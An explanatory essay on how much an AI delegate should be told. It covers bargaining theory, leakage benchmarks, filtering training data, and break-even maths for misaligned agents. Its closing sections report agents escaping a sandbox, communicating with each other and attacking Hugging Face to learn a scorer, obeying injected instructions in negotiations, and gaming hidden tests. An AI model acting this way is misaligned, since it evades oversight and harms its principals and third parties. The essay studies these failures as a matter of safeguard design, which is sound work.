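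## What does a delegate's ignorance protect when it deals with outsiders?

If an AI that prices a used camera also has to sell it, buyers would gain by learning the lowest price the owner would accept. A delegate can't reveal a fact it doesn't know, so keeping it ignorant can protect the principal from outsiders even if the delegate is completely loyal. But the delegate may turn out to need the missing fact.

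People have started using AI agents to bargain for them. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a week-long market that Anthropic ran in December 2025. Claude agents bargained for about 70 people and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. The agents knew the prices their principals hoped to get or were willing to pay.

### A negotiator who can't give way

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argues that a negotiator can gain from having less freedom. His example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer. A seller who knows this has little reason to believe the buyer's claim that they will pay at most $16,000. But suppose the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months. If the seller knows this and hasn't already made a similar commitment, they must take $16,000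 or lose the sale.

An agent that can't concede has an advantage in a negotiation, whatever it knows about its principal's true limit. If it also doesn't know that limit, it can't reveal it. A principal can get both protections by giving the delegate a single figure that is stricter than the true limit.

Suppose the camera's owner would accept $60 or more, and a buyer would pay up to $100. If neither side reveals its limit, assume they settle halfway, at $80. If the delegate reveals its limit, assume the buyer offers that amount and won't go higher. The owner can tell the delegate about the $60 reserve, or tell it only "not below $80". The table shows the owner's gain over $60, and what happens if the buyer would pay only $70.

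| What the delegate knows | Buyer would pay $100 | Buyer would pay $70 |
|---|---|---|
| $60 reserve, kept secret | Sells at $80, gain $20 | Sells at $65, gain $5 |
| $60 reserve, revealed | Sells at $60, gain $0 | Sells at $60, gain $0 |
| "Not below $80", kept secret | Sells at $90, gain $30 | No sale |
| "Not below $80", revealed | Sells at $80, gain $20 | No sale |

If the two kinds of buyer are equally common, a delegate that knows the reserve and never reveals it gains the owner $12.50 on average. A delegate with the $80 floor gains the owner $15 on average if it keeps the floor secret and $10 if it always reveals the floor. So a delegate that always reveals the floor is better for the owner than one that knows the reserve and reveals it more than one time in five.

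The floor is less attractive when most buyers have low limits. If only a quarter of buyers would pay $100, the floor yields at most $7.50 on average, compared with $8.75 for a discreet delegate that knows the reserve.

The owner could save the $70 sale by letting the delegate ask for new instructions. But a buyer who knows this and would pay $100 may claim a limit of $70. Schelling stresses that the other side must be able to see that the instructions are fixed, or the principal gains nothing by giving up flexibility. He also warns of stalemate. If the buyer sends a delegate with a fixed limit of $75, there is no sale, even when both principals would have gained from one.

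Keeping the reserve secret doesn't depend on what the buyer believes. Even a buyer who doubts that the floor is real can't get the $60 figure from a delegate that has never seen it.

Similar reasoning applies to threats. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock. A robber who believes the sign has no reason to threaten the driver. Schelling (1980) makes a related point about the secret ballot in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Nobody gains by bribing or threatening voters who can't prove how they voted. But this protection works only if the person making the threat knows about it, so a robber who doesn't believe the sign may still attack the driver.

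Conrads and Irlenbusch (2013) tested Schelling's idea in *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining*, using a game where one person makes an offer and another accepts or rejects it. Proposers who didn't know what their offer was worth to the other person almost always got the outcome they liked best. Choosing to stay ignorant also helped them if the other person couldn't tell whether the ignorance was deliberate. These proposers didn't know the other person's payoff, rather than their own limit, so the experiment supports Schelling's general idea but doesn't test an instruction like "not below $80".

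### Do AI delegates keep secrets?

The case for hiding the reserve from an AI depends on how often the AI would otherwise reveal it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) gives an example in which an AI sought a credit from an internet provider that had offered $140. The AI asked for $165 but mentioned that its client needed at least $145, and they settled on $145.

Liu tested 17 open-weight models, each in 1,435 simulated negotiations. The models stated their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Eleven did so in more than 20% of negotiations. Above that rate, the $80 floor was always better when the two kinds of buyer were equally common. All but one model stated the limit more often than it agreed to a deal that broke it, so a model that obeys a limit won't necessarily keep it secret. However, Liu tested no frontier models and ran the models with little or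 no reasoning.

*Loyal Agents*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), covers stronger models and a wider range of secrets. Its test cases include rent negotiations, insurance claims and job applications. Each private fact has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much harm disclosing it could do. A model playing the other side reads the agent's reply and tries to work out the private facts. Another model then gives each fact a score of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 for how much of it was recovered. Leakage is the weighted average of these scores.

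For example, suppose an AI is negotiating a lease for a tenant. The landlord works out the tenant's maximum rent exactly (weight 3), gets a vague idea of their deadline (weight 2), and learns nothing about a minor third fact (weight 1). Leakage is then (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.33 + 1 × 0)/6 = 0.61.

Huang and colleagues also scored how well each reply advanced the principal's task. They then trained three small models with a reward for useful replies and a penalty for leakage:

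| Model | Usefulness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 63% | 6% |
| Marin-8B | 51% | 57% |
| Marin-8B, trained | 62% | 13% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52% | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 60% | 19% |

Prompting was less reliable than training. A prompt about loyalty cut Llama's leakage from 37% to 19% but barely changed Marin's, and Claude Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more with the prompt.

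Most of the leaks that remained after training happened when an agent making a legitimate request added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. These extra facts didn't generally make the replies more useful, since usefulness and leakage were almost uncorrelated. Huang and colleagues designed the scenarios so that the agent never needs the private facts to complete the task, so a principal could withhold them and eliminate the leakage without hurting the agent's performance. A price limit is harder to withhold, because a delegate without any limit can't tell when to walk away.

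An agent can also protect secrets by refusing to cooperate. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models that represented one person while talking to another. On new test items, one group of models leaked in 18% of conversations and failed to carry out a legitimate request in 9%. A more guarded group leaked in only 1% but failed to carry out a legitimate request in 82%. Li and Shi conclude that the prompts and training methods they tried reduce one failure only by increasing the other.

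Huang and colleagues' training did somewhat better. On Li and Shi's benchmark, it cut Qwen3-4B's rate of missed requests from 41.7% to 11.1%, and leaks fell slightly, from 12.0% to 10.2%. So a model can become much less obstructive without leaking more, although this result gives little indication of how far leaks can fall.

An agent that never mentions its limit can still reveal it through its offers. If a seller's agent asks for $120, then $90, $75 and $67.50, a buyer may notice that it is moving halfway towards $60 each time. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) tests a defence that adds random variation to the offers. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, this made an observer's guesses about the limit 43% to 50% less accurate, and 90.4% of the negotiations still succeeded. A delegate given only an $80 floor doesn't need this defence to protect the $60 reserve, because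 its offers can reveal only the floor.

### How much does a leaked limit cost?

A leaked limit does harm only if the other side uses it. In Liu's tests, the other side was a program that offered exactly the negotiator's limit once it was disclosed, then held that offer. A carefully designed rule-based negotiator got 70% of the best available gain against this program. When Liu added one sentence in which the negotiator stated its limit, the gain fell to zero. For two language models, the same disclosure reduced the gain by 30 to 32 percentage points. That comparison includes only negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the added sentence, and in which the model hadn't revealed the limit on its own.

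Liu acknowledges that this program is harsher than current AI negotiators. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of AIs bargain over groceries. Sometimes one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range its opponent's could fall in. With all five models, the side that knew both limits got the worse price, though in theory it should get the better one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers got 70% of the total gain when only the seller knew both limits, and the sellers got 68% when only the buyer knew them.

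The informed agents tried to exploit what they knew. One seller called $1.95 a fair price, about 51% above its true limit of $1.29. But the uninformed side made ambitious offers, and the informed side tended to concede towards them. This suggests that a principal who knows the other side's limit may do better by not telling the delegate. The advice may not last, because Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training agents to make more money improved their bargaining and made them less honest.

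Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar weakness in agents that knew the other side's preferences. The agents could describe those preferences accurately but didn't reliably get better deals. Opening offers had more influence on the outcome.

More recent models differ widely in how they respond to learning the other side's limit. Erdogan and colleagues had two copies of the same model bargain over a price. The copies learned only whether a mutually beneficial deal was possible in one version, and each learned the other's exact limit in the other version. An equal split scored 1 and no deal scored 0. Learning the exact limits raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17.

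In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, some models demanded so much when they had exact information that profitable trades failed. Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 95% of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers and the sellers ranked, but 64% when they knew everyone's exact limits. A leaked limit can therefore hurt a principal even if the other side's AI negotiator fails to exploit it, because both sides may lose the deal.

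Erdogan and colleagues also mention that a mediator, instead of the negotiators, could be given the exact limits. The mediator could tell the camera's owner that a deal with the $70 buyer is possible without revealing either limit. The owner could then lower the floor for that buyer and keep it for others. But the buyer would still learn that the owner might accept less than $70, and a buyer who would pay $100 could give the mediator a false limit to get the lower floor too.

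### Passing on only what the task needs

Need-to-know designs withhold the secret from the agent, so they don't rely on its discretion. In Zhang's role-playing experiments, an instruction to ignore a fact left much of the leak in place, while removing the fact eliminated it.

AirGapAgent, which Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies this idea to assistants that deal with outside apps. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the defence gives the agent access only to data relevant to the task. Suppose an assistant is booking a restaurant for someone whose files include a medical diagnosis. The agent that talks to the restaurant gets only the date, time and number of guests. If the restaurant's software sends a false claim that the diagnosis is urgently needed, the agent can't disclose it because it doesn't have it.

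Limiting what the agent knows protects the user only if the system chooses the right data to share. A restaurant taking a booking might have a good reason to ask about allergies, which the system had classed as medical and withheld from the agent. The agent must then interrupt the user, book without mentioning any allergy, or give up. This design works better for forms with predictable questions than for long negotiations in which new questions keep coming up.

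The user's willingness to share information also matters. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 169 people to judge messages that shared private information in 60 everyday situations. Participants were less willing to accept identifying details when an AI agent shared them than when a person did. A rule based on what people normally tell each other may therefore let an AI share too much.

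A principal can also apply the need-to-know idea to prices. In Liu's negotiations, the principal sets one price that the agent may accept on its own and a less favourable one that it may accept only with approval. The agent knows both. A principal could instead give it only the first price and have it ask about any worse offer, so the agent would never learn the true limit. Liu's simulated principal answers such questions, each of which takes one turn. A buyer who knew about the arrangement could still try to exploit it by making low offers.

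Withholding data isn't enough if an outsider can take control of the agent. In Liu's tests, the other side sometimes hid an instruction in its message, such as a demand for the principal's identity details. Models followed these instructions 5% to 57% of the time. The hidden instructions also lowered by 12 percentage points the share of negotiations that reached the right outcome without breaking the principal's rules.

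CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates trusted instructions from untrusted content. One model receives the user's request, but not the emails or web pages, and writes a plan as a short program. Another model reads the outside content and extracts the facts the plan requires, but it can't send messages or use other tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break the user's rules. For example, it could stop the system from sending a bank statement to an address found in a stranger's email.

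A planning model that never reads outside content can't follow instructions hidden in it. The content can still supply false facts, such as a wrong price. This separation also rules out some legitimate tasks. If a user says "do what Dana's email asks", the plan has to depend on an email the planning model can't see. The user would have to read the email and give the instruction directly, or relax the separation.

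Abdelnabi and colleagues' 2025 "firewall" design filters incoming messages to block manipulation and outgoing messages to block private data. According to Huang and colleagues, it reduced successful attacks and leaks and maintained the quality of the agents' work.

Other protections can make deals less likely or leave secrets exposed. When Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B the loyalty prompt from Li and Shi's study, the model broke the principal's rules less often, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. The share that ended correctly without breaking any rules also fell, by 7 percentage points. Liu also tested software that blocked nearly all unauthorised agreements. The software didn't check the model's messages, so the model revealed just as many secrets as before.

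### Agents that inspect a secret and then forget it

Some tasks can't be done without seeing the secret, such as deciding whether a piece of information is worth buying. Suppose a data set is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing to the buyer. The seller knows which it is, and won't sell a good data set for less than $60. A buyer who can't look at the data will pay at most $50, so no good data sets are sold. But if the seller lets the buyer look first, the buyer may copy the data and no longer need to pay. This problem is called Arrow's information paradox, after the economist Kenneth Arrow, who described it.

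In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) propose using an agent that can commit to forgetting. The buyer pays in advance through an intermediary, and the buyer's agent inspects the data. If the agent approves, the buyer keeps the data and the seller keeps the money. Otherwise, the buyer gets a refund once the agent has forgotten what it saw. A good data set can then sell for any price between $60 and $100. The buyer can also require the seller to forget the data, so the seller can't resell it to a competitor.

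People can't prove they have forgotten something, and the owner of an ordinary AI could keep a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun therefore suggest running the agent in a *trusted execution environment*, secure hardware that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine. Outsiders can check which program is running inside, including whether it deletes its data afterwards. In one test they cite, this kind of protection slowed AI chips by no more than 7%. Attackers have still extracted secrets from such hardware by observing patterns such as timing and memory use.

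The same hardware might help with Schelling's problem of making fixed instructions visible. A buyer could check that a seller's agent really has an $80 floor and no way of asking for a lower one. (Companies can also reset an AI to hide which tasks are tests, but there the purpose is to keep the AI itself uncertain rather than to reassure an outsider.)

An agent that forgets what it inspected keeps the details private, but its verdict still reveals something. If a company sends an agent to inspect a rival's design and the agent advises against buying it, the company learns that the design probably isn't much better than its own.

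Forgetting can also help a seller who would otherwise learn too much about a customer. Suppose a customer may buy one item today and another tomorrow. The most they would pay for an item is the same on both days and equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. A seller who remembers today's sale can charge more tomorrow. A customer who anticipates this may refuse a good price today to avoid looking willing to pay more.

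In Schlegel and Sun's example, a seller who remembers customers charges 0.3 on the first day. Customers who would pay at least 0.6 buy, and pay 0.6 on the second day. The seller offers the rest 0.3 again, and those who would pay at least that much buy. The average revenue per customer is 0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45. (The paper's printed calculation swaps two of these weights, but its total is correct.) A seller who forgets customers charges 0.5 each day. Half of customers buy on both days, so the average revenue per customer is 0.5.

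The forgetful seller does better because customers no longer have a reason to hide what they would pay. But customers' average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, so a shop's AI forgetting every visit doesn't necessarily lead to lower prices.

Forgetting can also make a negotiator harder to wear down. Schlegel and Sun describe a rug buyer who offers $4,000 and a seller who asks for $10,000, each hoping the other will give in. If the buyer visibly can't remember how long they have been bargaining, the seller gains nothing by holding out. In one equilibrium, the seller gives in and accepts the $4,000. Schlegel and Sun's results are theoretical, and they didn't test them on real AI agents.

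In principle, two agents that can forget could also make the camera sale possible. The owner's agent and the buyer's agent could meet in a secure environment, compare their limits of $60 and $70, and report only a price of $65 or "no deal". If the talks failed, neither principal would learn the other's exact limit. But if the buyer knows that the agents split the difference, a price of $65 reveals the owner's $60 limit. Even if the agents forget, the buyer also has a reason to lie, since giving its agent a false limit of $62 would lower the price to $61. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that when both sides have private limits, in general no voluntary arrangement that gives them a reason to be honest can guarantee every worthwhile trade.

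## How should lost capability be weighed against the benefits?

A seller who hides the reserve price from an agent loses some sales to keep it secret. Any restriction on information involves a similar trade. The principal loses some value on ordinary tasks because the delegate lacks information, but limits the harm that a misaligned delegate can do. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely the delegate is to be misaligned and on whether the restriction actually keeps the information from it.

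### Delegating everything or delegating one kind of task

A delegate can be good enough for one kind of decision and not for another. Suppose an assistant shares the traveller's goals but is overconfident. When it gives a 90% chance that a meeting will end on time, the true chance is 70%. An earlier, non-refundable ticket gains the traveller 1 if the meeting ends on time and loses 4 if it overruns. The assistant buys the ticket because it expects it to be worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, but the ticket is really worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. If the traveller lost only 1 from an overrun, the ticket would be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and buying it would be right.

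To let the assistant decide about every possible ticket, the traveller would need total trust, the condition from Dorst and colleagues. In symbols, for every option X and every amount t,

E[X | the delegate expects X to be worth at least t] ≥ t,

where E is the principal's own expectation. The overconfident assistant fails when t is 0.5, because a traveller who learns that it expects 0.5 from the first ticket should expect −0.5. Dorst and colleagues proved that total trust is also enough, as long as the delegate shares the principal's goals.

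Herrmann and colleagues extend this result to delegates with different goals. To delegate every decision, a principal who knows what the delegate believes and wants must agree with its preferences between any two options. A traveller and an assistant that disagree about changeable tickets only when the chance of an overrun is between 30% and 50% don't meet this condition, because the delegated decisions would include those tickets. Narrowing the range makes such decisions rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment.

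A delegate can meet a much lower standard if it will make only one kind of decision. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, someone who thinks rain is 50% likely will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price they don't yet know. Their delegate is badly underconfident. It says 60% whenever it will rain and 40% whenever it won't. At a price of 0.9, the delegate turns down bets that are certain to win, but the person would have turned them down too. At a price of 0.5, the delegate takes only the winning bets and gains 0.25 on average, while the person alone would expect 0. Delegating is never worse than deciding alone, whatever the price, even though the two would sometimes disagree.

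When the delegate's goals also differ from the principal's, the principal has to weigh the gain from the delegate's knowledge against the loss from its misalignment. Herrmann and colleagues describe a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Someone who always opens it gets 2 on average. A delegate can rule out one of the two wrong values before deciding. If it were aligned, this would raise the average to 2.33. But the delegate overvalues the contents by 4 half the time and undervalues them by 3 the other half, which lowers the average to 1.92. The principal should therefore open the box without the delegate's help.

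A delegate's reach, meaning the options it has access to, can change whether delegating is worthwhile. In another example, the principal has access to three boxes and gets 0.67 on average by opening only those worth opening. The delegate has access to two more, worth 2.5 and 5 on average, which raises the average to 1.9. Delegating would be worthwhile even if the delegate kept up to 1.23 for itself each time. (Herrmann and colleagues rank the choices by a score that counts missed gains twice, but ranking by average gives the same order in both box examples.) Withholding information mainly reduces accuracy, but it can also reduce reach. For example, an assistant without the traveller's airline login can't book members' fares.

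### A break-even calculation

Suppose a principal can give an AI full information, give it restricted information, or not delegate at all. The payoffs are invented:

| | AI is aligned | AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 10 | −40 |
| Restricted information | 7 | −5 |
| No delegation | 0 | 0 |

If m is the probability of misalignment, delegating is worth 10 − 50m on average with full information and 7 − 12m with restricted information. Restriction is better when m is above 3/38, or about 7.9%. With full information, the principal would have to stop delegating when m reaches 20%. Restriction raises that limit to 7/12, or about 58%, so the principal can use an AI that would otherwise be too risky.

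The lower threshold is c/(c + h), where c is the capability lost with an aligned AI and h is the harm avoided with a misaligned one. The principal should restrict information when m, the probability that the AI is misaligned, is above this threshold. With c = 3 and h = 35, the threshold is 7.9%. If the misaligned AI could do ten times as much damage with full information, the threshold would fall to about 0.75%.

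Now suppose an aligned AI respects the restriction, but a misaligned one gets around it half the time and then does the full damage of 40. The misaligned AI's average payoff to the principal falls from −5 to −22.5. Restriction is now better than full information only when m is above 14.6%, and better than not delegating only when m is below 23.7%.

| Chance of misalignment | Full information | Restriction that holds | Restriction that fails half the time |
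|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| 15% | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 30% | −5.0 | 3.4 | −1.9 |
| 60% | −20.0 | −0.2 | −10.7 |

If the restriction fails more than about 66% of the time, it is never the best choice. A principal who trusts the AI enough to accept the remaining risk would do better to give it full information, and one who doesn't should not delegate.

### Does ignorance last if it starts in training?

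A developer can make a restriction harder to get around by removing material before the model learns from it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tested this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The strongest filter removed every document containing two or more blocklisted terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. On one kind of test about the removed topics, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

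More precise filters can remove individual words instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, lost a little ability in biology, and matched unfiltered models in other subjects. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30.

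Anyone who can download a model can try to train it on the missing material. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining, whereas the filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who had suitable text and knew how to retrain a model could reverse this filtering for less than $100.

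Maiwald and colleagues also filtered viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Retraining restored most of the lost performance and cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model.

Developers may be able to make retraining harder. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also trained a model to get worse at medicine while it was learning everything else. To reach an unfiltered model's level, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that slow relearning isn't always due to missing information. The researchers changed some of the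 numbers inside the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model without changing its behaviour, and in their tests it then relearned more slowly than the filtered one.

Retraining is a threat mainly when outsiders have a copy of the model. A principal who uses a model through a company's service has more reason to worry about what the model reads while working. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about the removed topics when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could undo much of the filter's effect. A safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material helped, but no combination of safeguards the researchers tested could withstand both retraining and supplied passages.

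This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps control of its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could store the sensitive facts in a separate database and give only trusted users access to it. The model could then use those facts when answering a vaccine researcher but not when answering a stranger.

### When agents look for what they aren't told

Sandboxes can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible.

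The agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they got them. Withholding a fact can therefore cause harm if an agent badly wants it and is willing to break rules to get it. In the break-even example, a misaligned AI with restricted information might cause damage greater than 5, even if it never gets the information.

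The agents also shared what they learned, so a principal who runs many copies of an AI can't treat each copy's chance of escape separately. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of finding a way around the restriction, and any copy that finds one tells the rest. With 100 copies, the chance that the restriction fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In the break-even example, restriction would then be the best choice only when the chance of misalignment is between 19.0% and 20.5%.

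One incident isn't enough to estimate how often sandboxes fail, and METR had to rely on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to analyse most of the transcripts. But the incident shows that a principal shouldn't assume a failure rate of zero just because the design calls for isolation.

### Delegates that choose how much to learn

A principal's limits on what a delegate may do can also affect how much it tries to find out. *Benefiting from bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) studies a delegate that starts out uninformed and decides how hard to research after seeing which actions it may take. If the principal leaves the delegate almost no choice, it has little reason to research, which adds to the capability lost by restricting its actions.

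Suppose the AI that buys server capacity must now do research to learn the right amount, which is between 0 and 1, and more effort gives it a better chance of succeeding. An unbiased AI that learns nothing would buy 0.5. If the company bans amounts between 0.4 and 0.6, failing to learn becomes worse for the AI, so it tries harder. With one of Ball and Gao's formulas for the cost of effort, the results are:

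| AI's bias | Banned amounts | Chance it learns the answer | Company's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 81% | 0.0157 |
| None | 0.40 to 0.60 | 84% | 0.0152 |
| 0.02 | 0.42 to 0.62 | 84% | 0.0150 |

The slightly biased AI is the best of the three for the company. When an unbiased AI fails to learn the answer, the ban makes it buy 0.4 (or 0.6), which is 0.1 away from the company's best guess. The biased AI would otherwise buy 0.52, but the ban makes it buy 0.42 (if ties go the company's way), which is only 0.08 away. Ball and Gao prove that, for a range of cost formulas, a principal prefers a delegate with a small bias to an unbiased one. But the best bias in this kind of example is at most about 0.045, so the result doesn't justify using a badly misaligned delegate.

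An AI has a reason to limit its research only if research uses up something it tries to save, such as time or computing power. Otherwise, it will learn whatever it can, and the principal has to rely on blocking its sources.

### People misjudge how closely an AI matches them

The break-even calculation needs an estimate of how likely the AI is to act against the principal's wishes. People may get this badly wrong. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 people in the US make nine decisions about money, then predict what an AI would choose on a user's behalf. The AI was GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Here are three of the decisions:

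| Decision | People's average choice | Their prediction for the AI | AI's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet on a risky gamble, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| How often they cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants also projected their own tastes onto the AI. If someone gave the stranger 10 tokens more than average, they predicted, on average, that the AI would give about 3.5 more. People with more experience of AI made no better predictions.

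The experiment measured predictions, not delegation, but He and colleagues use a model to show how such mistakes could harm users. Suppose a user notices only half of an AI's bias. Delegating produces a loss equal to the square of the bias, while making a default choice produces a loss of 1. If the bias is 2.2, the user thinks it is 1.1, expects a loss of 1.21 from delegating, and makes the default choice instead. If the developer reduces the bias to 1.8, the user expects a loss of 0.81 and delegates, but the actual loss is 3.24, so the user is worse off than before even though the AI is better aligned.

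Overconfidence in an AI's alignment also makes restrictions look less useful than they are. In the break-even example, a principal who thinks the chance of misalignment is 5% would choose full information. If the chance is really 15%, full information earns 2.5 on average, less than half of the 5.2 the principal would get from a restriction that holds.

A principal can reduce the guesswork by trying different arrangements and tracking the results. In simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, a principal who repeatedly chose whether to delegate learned the better policy over time. They recommend this approach for low-stakes, repeated tasks, since a single mistake can do too much harm when the stakes are high. The approach also works poorly if a misaligned AI behaves well during the trial.

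### Other ways to limit the harm

Withholding information has to compete with other safeguards. At a 15% chance of misalignment, a restriction that holds is worth 5.2. A principal who gives the AI full information could do equally well in several ways:

- Narrower permissions, if they lower an aligned AI's value from 10 to 9 and limit a misaligned AI's damage to about 16.
- Human approval, if reviewing costs 1 per task and the reviewer stops about 62% of the damage without blocking anything useful.
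- A better-aligned model, if it reduces the chance of misalignment from 15% to 9.6%.

Tomašev and colleagues list task features that help a principal choose between these options. If people can easily check the result, the principal can give the AI more information and inspect what it produces. If the AI could do something irreversible, such as deleting a database or making a trade, tighter control over its actions is more valuable. The choice is harder for tasks that need a lot of background, because the information that makes the AI useful is often sensitive.

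Human approval becomes a weaker safeguard as reviewers' workload grows. Tomašev and colleagues note that the number of agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors depends on the task. A reviewer may also know too little to judge a request, like the warehouse operator who couldn't see the robot's sensor data. An agent that escapes a sandbox gains new actions as well as new information, so limits on permissions can fail in the same way as limits on information. A better-aligned model avoids these problems, but the principal may have no reliable way to confirm that it is better aligned.

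Combining safeguards doesn't always help. Suppose the principal adds the same human approval to the restriction. If the restriction holds, the average payoff falls from 5.2 to 4.7, because too little harm remains to justify the reviews. If the restriction fails half the time, approval raises the average payoff from 2.6 to 3.7.

### Applying the method to three assistants

A principal can do the same calculation for each piece of information an AI might receive. Suppose a rich traveller wants a shopping assistant to find the cheapest flight, and steering would add $208 to the fare, the gap that Gemini 2.5 Flash showed between rich and poor users. The traveller could keep the assistant out of the inbox and paste in the meeting details by hand, which takes $10 worth of effort. If this prevents the steering, it is worthwhile when the chance of steering would otherwise be above 10/208, or about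 4.8%.

A price limit is a strong alternative to hiding the inbox. With a $200 limit, steering can add at most $109, so hiding the inbox is worthwhile only if the chance of steering is above about 9%. The traveller should set the limit first, because it has almost no downside and works even if the assistant infers their wealth from other clues. If they are buying health insurance instead, the assistant needs their medical history but usually not their investment statements.

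A medical adviser needs much more background, so withholding the wrong fact can be dangerous. Suppose a patient's list of medicines is worth 30 if the adviser is aligned, because it reveals harmful interactions, and hiding it from a misaligned adviser would prevent harm worth 5. The patient should hide the list only if the chance of misalignment is above 30/35, or about 86%, so in practice they should share it.

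If the patient wants an independent second opinion, it may be worth hiding the first doctor's diagnosis from the adviser. Suppose hiding it loses 1 unit of benefit when the adviser would have used it well, and gains 5 units when the adviser would have simply repeated it. Hiding it is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1/6 chance that the adviser would repeat it. The patient's doctor can reveal the diagnosis afterwards and ask the adviser to explain any disagreement. A doctor should also approve any treatment, since some mistakes are irreversible.

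Removing medical knowledge in training would be a poor way to make this adviser more cautious. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models often gave fluent but false answers to medical questions. The filter makes more sense for a general chatbot that shouldn't give medical advice at all. After being trained to refuse medical questions, models whose training data had the medical words removed refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary requests.

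A coding agent usually needs to see the source code, but it rarely needs customers' records or the password to the live system. Suppose hiding the password slows the work but, if the agent is misaligned, prevents damage 100 times as large as that loss. Hiding it is worthwhile if the chance of misalignment is above about 1%, or about 2% if the agent would find the password half the time anyway. The company can replace customer records with invented ones, so hiding the real records also does little to hinder the work.

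It is harder to make a coding agent ignorant of hacking, because an agent that finds and fixes security flaws needs much of the same knowledge as one that exploits them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this overlap as an unsolved problem for data filtering. A company that wants help with security will probably have to let the agent keep this knowledge and limit its access to networks and live systems instead.

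The company may also want to hide the tests it uses to score the agent's work, so that the agent can't write code that passes them without doing the job. If it does, the July incident suggests that it should give the agent a legitimate way to report that a task is impossible. It should also check whether copies of the agent can communicate through shared tools, and require a person's approval before the agent deletes data or changes the live system.
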